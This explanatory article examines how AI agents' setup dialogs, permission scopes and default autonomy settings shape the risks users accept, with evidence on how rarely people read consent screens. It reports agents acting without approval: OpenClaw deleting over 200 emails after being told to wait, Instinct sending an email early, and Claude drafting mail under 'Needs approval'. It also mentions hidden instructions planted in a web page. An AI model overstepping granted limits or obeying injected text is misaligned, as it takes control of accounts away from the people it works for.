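# Setup Dialogs, Default Settings and the Risks Users Accept from AI Agents

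## What does a user decide when setting up an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running commands, sending email or making purchases. While a chatbot can answer a question about cheap flights to Lisbon, an agent can also buy the ticket. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed how researchers define and measure agents and found no standard definition. The leading developers also describe agents differently. OpenAI speaks of systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. Neither description specifies how much the system should do before it checks with anyone. The user decides part of that at setup, usually before seeing the agent do any work.

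### How a request becomes a chain of actions

Suppose someone installs a personal agent and types one request, "Clear my inbox and book the trip to Lisbon in May." The agent is built around a language model, which produces only text. The software around the model gives it a list of tools, each a named function, and the model calls a tool by writing its name and the details in a fixed format. The software runs the call and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes the next call, and the loop continues until it writes a final answer.

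Anthropic's *Gmail* page lists the tools Claude can use with a Gmail account, including search_threads, get_thread, label_thread, create_filter and send_message. With tools like these, an agent might handle the inbox half of the request by searching for unread threads, opening each one, labeling the newsletters, creating a filter to catch future ones and replying to the dentist. For the trip, it might look for free days in the calendar, compare fares in a web browser, pay with a stored card and write to the hotel about a late arrival.

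The user typed one sentence, and the agent may make dozens of calls to carry it out. The user didn't specify whether "clear" meant archive or delete, or how much the flight could cost, so the agent decides. Many of the calls only read information, but others change something, and some changes, such as sending an email or buying a non-refundable fare, are hard to undo.

In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) describes linking an agent called Instinct to Gmail and WhatsApp, then having it track flight prices, shortlist hotels and chase airlines for missing points. Instinct did most of this well. But while Bhatia was still working on a reply to a company's press representative, it sent the email without approval, though this caused no harm.

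### Four decisions at setup

A setup dialog is any screen at installation or first use where the user accepts, connects or chooses something. Users can make four different decisions on these screens, which stay in effect for very different lengths of time.

**Accepting a warning or terms** records that the vendor told the user something and that the user went ahead. It doesn't change what the agent can technically do. For example, the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, warns that one setting "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety". In a terminal, a notice linking to that documentation appears once, the first time a session starts in that setting by default. In the inbox-and-trip case, the user might click past a warning about possible mistakes in April. If the agent books the wrong week in June, the warning is no longer on the screen but the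 acceptance still stands, though it's uncertain how much it would count in a dispute.

**Connecting accounts.** When the user links Gmail, Google shows a consent screen with the access scopes that the app requests. Each scope is a named permission for a kind of data and a level of access to it. One Gmail scope lets an app view messages and settings, and another lets it send email on the user's behalf. A broader scope lets it read, compose and send email, and the broadest also lets it delete email permanently, bypassing the trash. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that meets their app's needs.

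The main distinction is between read access, which lets an agent see things, and write access, which lets it change them or act in the user's name. Google makes a similar distinction for agents that connect to Gmail, separating searching and retrieving messages from sending, forwarding and moving them to the trash. According to Nylas, a vendor of email-connection software, the mail provider itself rejects any call outside the granted scopes, so an app with a read-only connection cannot send email even if its code tries to. Read access still carries some risk, since a mailbox holds password-reset links and medical results, and an agent that can also browse the web can send that information elsewhere.

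A connection stays in place after the task it was set up for is finished. The user who linked Gmail for the Lisbon trip still has an agent that can open new mail in September. What the connection permits can also grow. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, a help page on linking Google accounts to Claude, said that Claude would by default ask before it sent, answered or forwarded an email, and that it could not read the contents of attachments. The current version says that Claude can open attachments of up to about 12 MB, and it limits the promise to ask to sessions "outside Auto mode". In Auto mode an automated check screens the actions, but Anthropic concedes that the check "can miss risky actions". Elsewhere Anthropic still describes the Gmail connector as read-only, so a user who looks this up could get the wrong answer. Disconnecting may not fully undo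 the access either. Bhatia, citing other users' reports, writes that Instinct keeps the emails it has already stored until the user separately requests their deletion.

**Choosing or inheriting an autonomy setting.** The autonomy setting fixes which actions the agent may take without asking. A user who chooses nothing gets the default, which differs from product to product. Claude Code illustrates most of the machinery:

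- A *permission prompt* is a request that the user allow or deny one action before the agent takes it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, prompts precede most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.
- An *allow rule* is a saved instruction that lets the agent take a class of actions without asking again. As Anthropic explains, a user can create one from the prompt itself, by picking "Yes, and don't ask again", and for commands the rule carries over to later sessions in the same project.
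- An *automated reviewer* is a separate model that checks each action and allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Claude Code's auto mode relies on one, although some routine actions skip the check.
- *Bypass mode* is a setting in which the agent asks for no approval at all. Anthropic's version keeps a few exceptions, and the company recommends it only for isolated environments.
- A *sandbox* is an enclosed environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach, whether or not anyone approved the action. It does not protect what the user puts inside. According to Docker's *Workspace trust*, an agent in one of Docker's sandboxes can change or delete any file in the shared folder without a prompt.

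For the traveller, an allow rule may have the most far-reaching effects. In April the agent asks to answer the hotel, and the traveller, tired of confirming replies and thinking only of the hotel, allows them all from then on. In July the same rule lets the agent answer the landlord without confirmation.

Agents that work with files on a computer often also ask whether the user trusts a folder or workspace. This question is about the folder's contents and whoever wrote them more than the agent, though it is easy to misread. Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, includes it as an optional feature. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, trusting a folder lets the program load that folder's own commands, its connections to outside tool servers, its hooks (which can intercept and modify the program's behaviour) and settings that override the user's. Some of those settings can approve tools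 automatically or switch off the sandbox, and the dialog flags them. In an untrusted folder, the agent asks before every tool call, even if the user has turned on automatic acceptance everywhere else. Similarly, according to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*, the code editor VS Code disables or limits AI agents, the terminal and extensions if the user refuses trust.

Gemini CLI saves the answer and does not ask again about the same folder. It also offers to trust the parent folder, which covers every subfolder. If the traveller keeps tickets in a Travel folder inside Documents and trusts Documents, Gemini CLI will also trust a trip-planning template downloaded into Documents weeks later, including any commands and settings inside it.

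### Five roles for the user

Vendors use prompts, rules and reviewers to shape how a user and an agent work together. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a five-level scale for this relationship as a whole. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and names each level after the role left to the user. The right-hand column below applies these levels to the inbox and the trip.

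| Level and user's role | Who does what | Control the user needs | Inbox and trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans; the agent helps on request | Planning stays with the user; the agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves | The user opens each email and asks for a draft reply |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and carry out parts of the work | Either side can hand over control; both see progress | The agent sorts newsletters while the user picks flights, and the user can step in at any point |
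| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | A way to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | The agent asks whether price or arrival time matters more, then searches again |
| 4. Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or an action is consequential | Approval requests, with conditions the user can set | The agent picks the flight and asks only before paying |
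| 5. Observer | The agent does everything | Activity logs and an emergency off switch | The user finds a ticket and an empty inbox |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability and its environment. In their example, the same model, with the same tools on the same computer, is asked to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms, while at level 5 the agent delivers a finished report with its own code and figures. A very capable agent may therefore have to consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-bounded task.

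They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they treat as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent's agency depends on the tools it has. An agent that runs all day in the background with only a calculator has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Different setup screens control the two. Connecting an account expands what the agent can do, and the autonomy setting changes how closely anyone watches it. A user can reduce risk by lowering either one.

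The framework is conceptual, and Feng and colleagues sketched its scenarios but did not test them on users. Autonomy also looks less separate from capability at level 4, where the agent must recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. They list this as an open problem. Recognising such actions is surely a capability, and a weak agent at level 4 may fail to ask when it should. Feng and colleagues also worry that users will approve actions without looking. They note that level 4 carries a risk similar to that of level 5 when a user can approve a dangerous action with one easy click. An agent's level is therefore only a partial guide to its risks.

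### Granting too much and granting too little

*Exposure* is the harm a user can expect from an agent, given what it can reach, how often it acts and how many of its errors go uncaught. *Calibration* is how well the autonomy a user grants fits the agent's reliability and the stakes of the task. High autonomy can be well calibrated when the stakes are low. For example, a user might let an agent label newsletters without asking but require approval before it pays for flights.

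In a well-known case, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an AI agent called OpenClaw too much access to her email. Fortune (2026) reported that her account of the incident made her the most talked-about person at the company for a day in February. According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had done well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Yue then connected it to her main inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she said so. It deleted more than 200 emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

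The case rests on Yue's own posts, and one incident can't show how often such things happen, but it does show how a careful user can go wrong. Yue had seen the agent work reliably in an inbox where mistakes mattered little, and she assumed it would be as reliable in one where they mattered more. She also believed that she had granted it very little. Her instructions were restrictive, but the agent was able to delete email, so it must have had write access, and her only safeguard was an instruction in the conversation. Anthropic warns that in its own product, the software enforces permission rules, whereas instructions in a prompt only shape what the model tries to do. Claude Code's automated reviewer does take account of limits that a user states in conversation, but Anthropic adds that such a limit can be lost when the software condenses a long session. With a read-only connection, the mail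 provider would have refused every deletion.

The harm from granting too little permission is harder to see, because it consists of work left undone. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants hesitated to give an agent any instruction at all because they were unsure how far it would go. Shome and colleagues called this "prompt gambling". Bhatia had misgivings about giving Instinct access to a mailbox, but had not been getting to important emails during a busy stretch before a wedding, and the agent solved that problem. In the running example, a cheap fare can sell out while a prompt waits on a phone in another room.

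In the same setup, a user can give an agent more access than the job needs and less freedom than it could safely use. For example, a user might grant the broadest Gmail scope, which includes permanent deletion, and then insist on approving every label.

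## What do current agents ask at setup, and what are their defaults?

Vendors choose the default answers to most setup questions and change them often, so any description of a setup flow needs a date. Between March and May 2026, OpenClaw twice changed the tools that a new installation starts with. In August, Claude Code stopped asking the user before most actions and began sending them to an automated reviewer.

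### OpenClaw's warning and the settings behind it

OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Its setup wizard opens with a warning. According to the early 2026 version, OpenClaw is "a hobby project" still in beta, the bot can read files and run actions if the user enables tools, and a bad prompt can trick it into doing unsafe things. Anyone uncomfortable with basic security is advised not to run the software. For everyone else, the recommended precautions are a sandbox, as few tools as possible, a list of approved senders, and keeping secrets out of any folder the agent can reach.

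The wizard then asks, "I understand this is powerful and inherently risky. Continue?" The cursor starts on No, so a user who only presses Enter cancels the installation. Few setup dialogs are this cautious. Someone who installs from a script can accept the risk in advance and skip the screen.

On a new machine, the next question offers QuickStart or a manual setup, which the documentation now calls Advanced, and the cursor starts on QuickStart. OpenClaw's *Onboarding (CLI)*, in its July 2026 version, lists the settings QuickStart fills in, several of which are strict. The gateway, the program that connects the model to its tools and chat apps, accepts connections only from the same computer and requires a secret token even for those. Only senders on a list can reach the agent through Telegram and WhatsApp, and the agent keeps its conversations with different people separate.

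All of these presets limit who can reach the agent. The presets for what the agent itself may do are much looser.

**Tools.** A tool profile is the set of tools an agent starts with. According to CoClaw (2026), a website that covers OpenClaw, new installations switched to a profile called "messaging" on 3 March 2026. OpenClaw listed this as a breaking change because new setups would no longer start with broad coding and system tools unless the user configured them. A later release changed the preset to "coding", which restored the tools for handling files and running programs, and by May OpenClaw listed "coding" in its setup guide. Both changes applied to new installations, so two people who accepted every preset a couple of months apart could get quite different agents.

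The project listed the second change as a fix, which suggests that its developers considered an agent without those tools broken. CoClaw makes a similar point about users. OpenClaw had attracted people by promising an assistant that edits files and runs commands on request, and the "messaging" profile removed much of that ability.

**Approvals.** On a machine with one trusted operator, OpenClaw by default runs commands without any permission prompt, which comes close to bypass mode. The documentation describes this as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, in its October 2026 version, calls the default "Full Access" and explains that an agent with it can have lasting changes made to OpenClaw's own configuration without a prompt, while a restricted agent needs a person to approve them. Some other limits still apply, including any tool or file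 restrictions the user has set.

An agent with the messaging tool can also write to any chat service the user has configured, even if the request came from a different one. This is now the default for existing users too when they upgrade, unless they have explicitly turned it off.

**Sandbox.** In the main session, OpenClaw runs tools directly on the computer unless the user configures a sandbox. Once the sandbox is on, the agent's tools by default use a separate workspace and can't access the usual one. The documentation gives "full access, no sandbox" as a common pattern for a personal agent, and suggests a sandbox with read-only tools for an agent shared by a family or workplace.

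Stricter settings do exist. In August 2026 OpenClaw documented four permission modes for a session:

- *Read-only* lets the agent read files inside the session's folder and refuses all commands.
- *Guarded* lets it write there as well, and a person reviews any command that isn't on an approved list.
- *Workspace* gives the same file access, but a language model does the reviewing and falls back on a person.
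- *Full* removes both the file limits and the reviewer.

Coding sessions that work in a separate copy of a project managed by OpenClaw start in workspace mode. Other sessions with no recorded mode follow the general configuration, which runs commands without prompts unless the user has made it stricter. OpenClaw recommends a reviewed mode called "auto" for coding agents, so the preset differs from the recommended setting.

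The QuickStart presets follow only part of the warning's advice. They apply the advice about approved senders, but leave the sandbox to the user and start with a fairly broad set of tools. A user could agree with the entire warning, accept QuickStart and still lack much of the protection the warning recommends.

This design makes some sense because OpenClaw is meant for a single owner who trusts the agent on their own machine. In that setting, the main danger comes from strangers, whom the presets keep out. But the bad prompts mentioned in the warning can also come from other sources. If the traveller asks the agent to compare hotels and one hotel's web page contains hidden instructions, the list of approved senders won't block those instructions.

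OpenClaw has since shortened its setup. According to its September release notes, *v2026.9.1*, the recommended Quick Start on a fresh installation can reuse the user's existing access to a coding agent, either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and open the dashboard after a single choice.

### Google Antigravity

Antigravity is Google's platform for running agents that write software. It began as an agent manager inside a code editor, and version 2.0 made it a standalone application in which one user can run several agents at once. In Google's November 2026 tutorial, a new user launching it for the first time signs in with a Google account, picks a colour theme, chooses plugins or ignores them, and accepts the terms, after which the agent is ready for its first conversation.

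The autonomy setting comes later, in each project's settings, where a "Security Preset" determines whether the user reviews all terminal commands and file access beforehand. Other settings cover when the agent must show its plan for review, which folders and web addresses it may open, and which outside tools it may call. A new project inherits the global permissions, which the user can override for that project alone. Users can therefore match the agent's autonomy to the risk of each project, but only if they open the settings page. A programmer could, for example, let an agent work freely in a practice folder and restrict it closely in the folder that holds a company's billing code.

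Google's tutorial gives beginners little reason to think about these screens. For the companion code editor's setup, which includes a step for "Default Actions", it advises readers to "Go with defaults for every step". It says the warning that appears as the editor starts is normal and tells readers to click Yes. When the agent later asks for permissions to carry out its plan, the tutorial asks readers to allow that too. The exercises are harmless, and a tutorial has to get people to the end, but someone who follows this one will have approved every prompt that came up before starting any work of their own.

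### Claude Code changes its default

Claude Code's default changed for existing users in August 2026. Until then, it asked for permission before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (24 March 2026) called that default "purposefully conservative" and introduced auto mode as a preview for Team plan customers. Anthropic extended auto mode to the Pro plan in May and made it generally available on 10 July.

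Also in July, Anthropic renamed its "default" mode, which asks for approval, to "Manual". A few weeks later, Manual stopped being the default mode, but the value "default" in the settings files still selects it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the switch on 7 August, to take effect on 14 August for individual subscribers and small teams. What happened next depended on what each user had done before:

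- **Switched.** Users who had never set a default received a notice, and their new sessions began in auto mode.
- **Asked once.** Users who had set a different default could get a single question about changing it. Declining left their setting as it was.
- **Left alone.** Nothing changed for users with a pinned default, or for teams whose administrator had set one. Large organisations on the Enterprise plan, and customers who reach Claude through the API or a cloud provider, could still opt in but did not have to.

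The first group must have included people who had never thought about the setting. It presumably also included people who liked approving each action but had never needed to choose that setting because it was already the default. The settings file looks the same for both, so Anthropic had no record of who preferred to approve each action and moved those people along with everyone else. They could switch back if they noticed the change. VS Code keeps its notice on the opening screen until the user dismisses it, while the terminal shows its notice only once.

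The exemption for large organisations was temporary. By late November, according to Anthropic's documentation, ordinary sessions started in auto mode by default on every plan and provider, provided the user had a recent enough version. The exception is organisations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Their sessions start in Manual mode, and the terminal shows how to switch. Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its own servers, in which case sessions start in Manual.

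Auto mode reduces the number of prompts and also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although Claude still asks when the user's request explicitly calls for it. The user therefore loses some chances to correct a misunderstanding as well as some chances to refuse an action. Auto mode is stricter in one respect. It suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, and restores the rule when the user leaves the mode.

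Auto mode also adds a permission prompt, which appears the first time Claude uses its file tools to read something outside the project folder. The user can allow or refuse this once, or give a permanent answer. A permanent "no" makes the file tools refuse such reads in every later session and in every mode.

Pressing Shift+Tab once returns the user to Manual for the session, and adding a line to a settings file makes the change permanent. From then on, however, most prompts for shell commands include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". A user who prefers to approve commands one by one will see that option many times a day and can accept it for the session with one hurried keypress.

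Anthropic justified the change with several tests, including an experiment in which its automated reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. The company also has a commercial interest in the change. It says that auto mode makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks running for hours, and that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. That figure is hard to interpret, because people who choose auto mode may differ from those who don't. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers on the affected plans for the computing the reviewer uses, which removed one reason to decline. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

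On 22 October Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before their organisations switched. This extended the default well beyond programmers. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but notes that its published data is specifically about Claude Code. A reviewer that is good at spotting destructive shell commands won't necessarily be as good at checking emails.

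Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists three modes for the browser extension: "Manually approve", "Automatically approve" and "Skip all approvals". "Automatically approve" is the default when the extension runs as part of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer work. Anthropic used to call the third mode "Act without asking". The new name makes it a little clearer that the user is giving up a check. According to the guide, this mode has no automatic review of actions either.

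In every mode, Claude in Chrome may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete emails and files, and it must get explicit permission before entering sensitive information into a website. For the trip to Lisbon, it could find the flight, but the traveller would have to buy it. Fixed limits like these protect users who have never opened the settings, but they also prevent users who would happily delegate the purchase from doing so.

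### Constant prompts or hidden review

Vendors document how permissions should work, and in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined how they work in practice. In late May and early June 2026, before Claude Code's default changed, they tested five commercial agents: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots with connected accounts, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, in which the model controls a remote browser. They set permissions, gave each agent tasks and checked whether it followed those settings.

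Michael and Roesner found that the products tended towards one of two extremes: interrupting the user constantly, or letting an automated system make decisions in ways the user could neither see nor adjust. ChatGPT's chatbot required approval for every action its permissions covered, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. At the other extreme, ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for the remote browser, and it freely did things there, such as opening Gmail, that needed approval in the chatbot.

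The Claude chatbot appeared to be in between. For each tool, users could choose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". But with "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval, and Claude, when asked, said that it had inferred permission from the request. An unsent draft does little harm, but the label implied that the user would check the action, and the software sometimes replaced that check with its own. Users could avoid this only by blocking the tool.

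In Claude Cowork, users could let a session read or delete files in a folder, but Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw that access inside the app. New sessions started without it, but old sessions stayed in the history and regained it when reopened.

Codex was more open about what it did. It asked the user for approval by default, and automated review was a separate setting that the user had to turn on. That setting applied to every tool in the session, so a user couldn't have the reviewer handle file edits while personally approving anything that went over the network.

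These walkthroughs cover only two companies. Both companies' software is closed, so Michael and Roesner had to infer the rules from what they saw. An automated reviewer may also decide differently on another day. The draft email shows that a "Needs approval" setting could let an action through, but not how often it did.

Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 systems, most of them from research papers, that let individual users set an agent's permissions. They looked for three qualities. The first is *low overhead*, meaning the user doesn't have to specify much. For example, six of the systems accept rules in plain language, and five predict the rules from the user's request or other context. The second is a *formal specification*, which states the rules precisely enough for software to analyse them. The third is *deterministic enforcement*, in which ordinary code or the user, rather than a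 language model, decides whether each action is allowed.

Twelve systems had low overhead, eleven had formal specifications and twelve had deterministic enforcement, but none had all three. AC4A and PRUDENTIA came close. AC4A lets users state rules in plain language or pick them from a list, but does not fully formalise them. PRUDENTIA has formal rules and deterministic enforcement, but prompts the user on every request. Researchers haven't escaped the trade-off between effort and control either, so it is not just a sign of careless product design. Michael and Roesner think it can be overcome, because various systems already combine two of the qualities.

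The commercial products were ahead on one point, since most of them let users change their permissions later. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly did, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. Michael and Roesner compared designs but did not test them on users, so their survey can't show which approach would prevent the most harm.

### ChatGPT's graded permissions and Muse's Sentinel

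ChatGPT's chatbot no longer matches their description. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, its current help page, lists four levels for connected apps:

- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before it reads anything from the app or changes anything.
- **Allow read actions:** It reads freely and asks before making changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions:** It also makes changes that it classes as low-risk. Riskier ones may need confirmation, or ChatGPT may refuse them outright.
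- **Allow all actions:** It does anything the app supports without further prompts. OpenAI labels this as carrying elevated risk.

The third level applies unless something overrides it. A user who connects a mailbox and changes nothing therefore gets an agent that can read the mail without asking and decides for itself which changes are minor. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need more review include sending an email, deleting a file, sharing health information and making a purchase. It gives no full list of low-risk actions, so a user can't work out in advance exactly what the default permits.

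The most permissive level takes more effort to reach because the standard selector for a whole account leaves it out, and it may be available only for a particular app or connected account. This is sensible, because a user can then grant it for a music app without also granting it for email. The approval card lets the user allow or deny the current action, but it may also let them allow all future low-risk actions for that account or, in some cases, choose "Always allow". Both are shortcuts to lasting permissions, much like an allow rule in Claude Code.

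Changing a permission also leaves the connection in place. If the user switches ChatGPT back to "Always ask" after the trip, ChatGPT still has the mailbox access that Google granted.

At the launch of Meta's personal agent Muse, Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reported that the agent works through a browser on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and that a separate system called Sentinel controls its access to the internet and connected services. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user. More sensitive actions are meant to require approval, while lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised go ahead. Meta's executives told Axios they were wary of asking about every small step because people may start to approve requests by reflex.

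Muse's permissions can also be unusually narrow. According to Meta, users can separate read access from write access and limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. The traveller could let Muse pay for a single flight this week and nothing else. Most connections and allow rules remain in force after the job they were made for, and these limits would address that. However, Axios was reporting Meta's own description, and a permission with an end date helps only if people choose it over a broader one.

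Muse has a default for data as well as for actions. Meta may use the queries people send to its models unless they turn this off. This setting is separate from approvals, so a user thinking about the agent buying the wrong ticket could easily miss it.

OpenClaw's QuickStart, Antigravity's first launch and a new user's first session in Claude Code all let a person start using a working agent without choosing an autonomy setting. The table describes each product as of the date shown.

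| Product and date | What the user is asked | What is preset | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw (warning early 2026; presets July–October 2026) | To accept the risk, with No selected; then QuickStart or Advanced, with QuickStart selected | "Coding" tools, commands without prompts, no sandbox; Telegram and WhatsApp messages only from approved senders | Run `openclaw configure`, or edit the tool, approval and sandbox settings |
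| Google Antigravity (November 2026) | Sign-in, theme, plugins and terms | Each project inherits the global permissions | Security Preset and other permissions in Project Settings |
| Claude Code (late November 2026) | New users see a notice; some users with another default get one question | Auto mode; Manual under the HIPAA configuration | Shift+Tab for one session; `defaultMode` in the settings file for all |
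| Claude in Chrome, Cowork side panel (current guide) | Approval when a check calls for it, and always for certain sensitive actions | Automatically approve | Menu beside the chat box; the panel remembers the choice |
| ChatGPT connected apps (current help page) | To connect an account; later, to approve some actions | Allow low-risk actions, unless another policy applies | Permissions under Settings, for the whole account or one connection |
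| ChatGPT agent mode (May–June 2026) | No permission questions for the remote browser | The agent acts without approval | Michael and Roesner found no setting |
| Codex (May–June 2026) | To approve actions as they come up | User approval; automated review off | Turn automated review on or off for the whole session |
| Muse (at launch, 2026) | To approve more sensitive actions | Sentinel checks actions; Meta may use queries | Limit access by service, task, transaction or time; opt out of data use |

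## Do people read and understand a consent dialog they see once?

A warning like the one that opens OpenClaw's setup wizard can protect users only if they notice it, read it, understand it and are willing to stop. Any of these steps can fail separately, and a fix for one may not help with another. Plainer wording, for example, won't help a user who never looked at the screen or one who understood the risk but had already decided to install.

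Researchers have studied all four failures in software licences, phone permissions, spyware notices and cookie banners. None of the studies below tested an AI agent's setup dialog, so any lesson for agents is drawn by analogy.

### Noticing the screen

The closest precedent is the page that Android phones once showed just before installing an app. It listed the permissions the app wanted, each for a resource such as the camera or the contact list, and the user could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online. They also interviewed 25 others and watched them install apps on their own phones. These participants thought the interviews were about how people choose apps. Once a participant had moved past the permissions page for a coupon app, the interviewer asked what had been on it.

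Of the 24 people in this part of the study, four had looked at the permissions. Ten hadn't looked but knew the page listed them, and ten didn't know the list existed. Four out of 24 is a rough estimate, but in the survey almost the same share, 17.5%, said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

Two of the ten who didn't know about the list thought the page contained legal terms, so they had never read it. A much larger experiment suggests that people are less careful with a dialog that looks like a legal document. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in twelve variations. The more the dialog resembled a licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell think licence screens had accustomed people to accepting whatever interrupted them. Polite requests, and button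 text that presented the decision as voluntary, made people less likely to consent. People who install a privacy tool presumably care about privacy more than most, so the general public may be even less careful.

An agent's warning could have the same problem if it appears among the legal terms. When Antigravity first launches, for example, users accept the terms in the same sequence in which they pick a colour theme.

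### Reading it

The evidence strongly suggests that people rarely read software licences. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. One or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. The software company PC Pitstop once hid an offer of money in its licence for anyone who got in touch. According to the company's *4 Years Later*, it took five months and more than 3,000 sales before someone did, and that person received $1,000.

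Log data from about 2,500 users of consumer software suggests that few people read a licence agreement, even when it fills the screen during installation instead of sitting behind a link. In *Do Users Read License Agreements?*, Sauro found that users spent a median of six seconds on the licence page, and estimated that at most 8% had read the whole agreement, assuming that doing so takes at least two minutes. Time on a page is an imperfect measure because someone can leave a licence open without reading it, but that error would make reading look more common than it is.

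People behave similarly on sign-up pages for online services. In one experiment, 543 people joined a fictitious social network called NameDrop, and 74% skipped its privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which should have taken about half an hour to read. All participants saw the terms of service, which should have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Obar, a York University professor who ran the experiment with Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, says that people click "I agree" quickly because they want what comes after it, and also blames the services for sign-up screens that make the text so easy to skip.

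Length is one reason people don't read consent dialogs. In *Blind Consent?*, a psychological study of click-through agreements, people said they skip them because they take too long, are all the same and leave no choice but to agree, among other reasons. In a second study, which used a simulated music website, changing how long the agreement seemed increased both comprehension and the share of people who refused. So at least some people will read an agreement, and act on it, if it looks short enough.

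Sauro also argues that anyone who wants the software has to accept the licence, so reading it changes nothing. This applies less to agents, because some setup screens offer real alternatives. OpenClaw, for example, lets users choose between QuickStart and Advanced, and someone who reads the options can end up with a differently configured agent.

### Understanding it

People who do read a dialog may still misunderstand it. Felt and colleagues asked each survey respondent what three randomly chosen permissions allowed an app to do. Only eight of the 302 people who answered all three questions got them all right, and the average score was 21%. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. About half the answers contained at least one correct option, so many people had a partial idea of what a permission meant.

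The wrong answers often came from the headings. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card as thought it let the app make calls. Respondents who said they had looked at permissions during their last installation scored higher, but averaged only 30%.

Even when participants in the interviews explained the permissions of an app they had recently used, on average 39% of their explanations were correct. Felt and colleagues then asked whether that app could send text messages without the user's knowledge. Nine of the 25 participants answered correctly, which was no better than guessing. One participant who answered incorrectly had some experience developing Android apps but didn't know whether texting needed its own permission. Android had 134 permissions, and a user had to know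 which ones were missing from an app's list to conclude that the app couldn't do something.

Some people refused apps because of permissions they had misunderstood. Five interviewees said they had decided against an app because of its permissions, but one of them couldn't explain any permission correctly and another correctly explained two out of seven. Refusing at a setup screen is therefore no better proof of understanding than accepting.

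People can also understand the subject and misjudge the button. In a field experiment on cookie banners, the notices that ask to track a visitor's browsing, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, found that fewer than 4% of participants were unsure what cookies do. Most could name sensible benefits and costs of sharing data. Yet 52.2% thought that closing a banner with the X meant rejecting cookies, and only 21.7% thought it meant accepting them. American websites usually treat it as acceptance. (A later passage of the paper swaps the two shares, but its introduction and survey results both give them in this order.)

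Users can make the same sort of mistake with agent settings. A user could know what an email draft is and still misunderstand what "Needs approval" does in the Claude chatbot.

### How the layout changes the answer

Farronato and colleagues also tested how far a banner's layout affects choices. They recruited 563 American adults, who installed a browser extension that showed one of six banner designs as they visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. When possible, the extension passed each choice on to the website, so the choices had consequences.

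When the banner displayed every option without favouring one, people accepted all cookies on 61% of visits during their own browsing and rejected them on 14%. Moving "reject all" to a settings page, one click away, cut rejections by 9.4 percentage points, or about two-thirds. On the assigned websites, the same change cut rejections by 17.8 points, from 24%. Hiding "accept all" had a larger effect and lowered acceptance by more than 40 points in both kinds of browsing. Changing the order or colour of the buttons changed acceptance by at most about four points.

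The finding on colour agrees with earlier work. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz and colleagues (2019) ran three experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German online shop. They varied features such as the position of the notice, the number of choices and the emphasis on one of them. Farronato and colleagues interpret the results as showing that visually emphasising one option had little effect.

Manipulative layouts are common. Lin (2026), in a later version of *Designing Consent*, cites a 2020 study by Nouwens and colleagues that found manipulative elements on more than 80% of the leading British websites it covered. Lin also reports a follow-up survey in which Americans and Europeans had similar privacy attitudes and banner preferences. The results are therefore less likely to be peculiar to American users.

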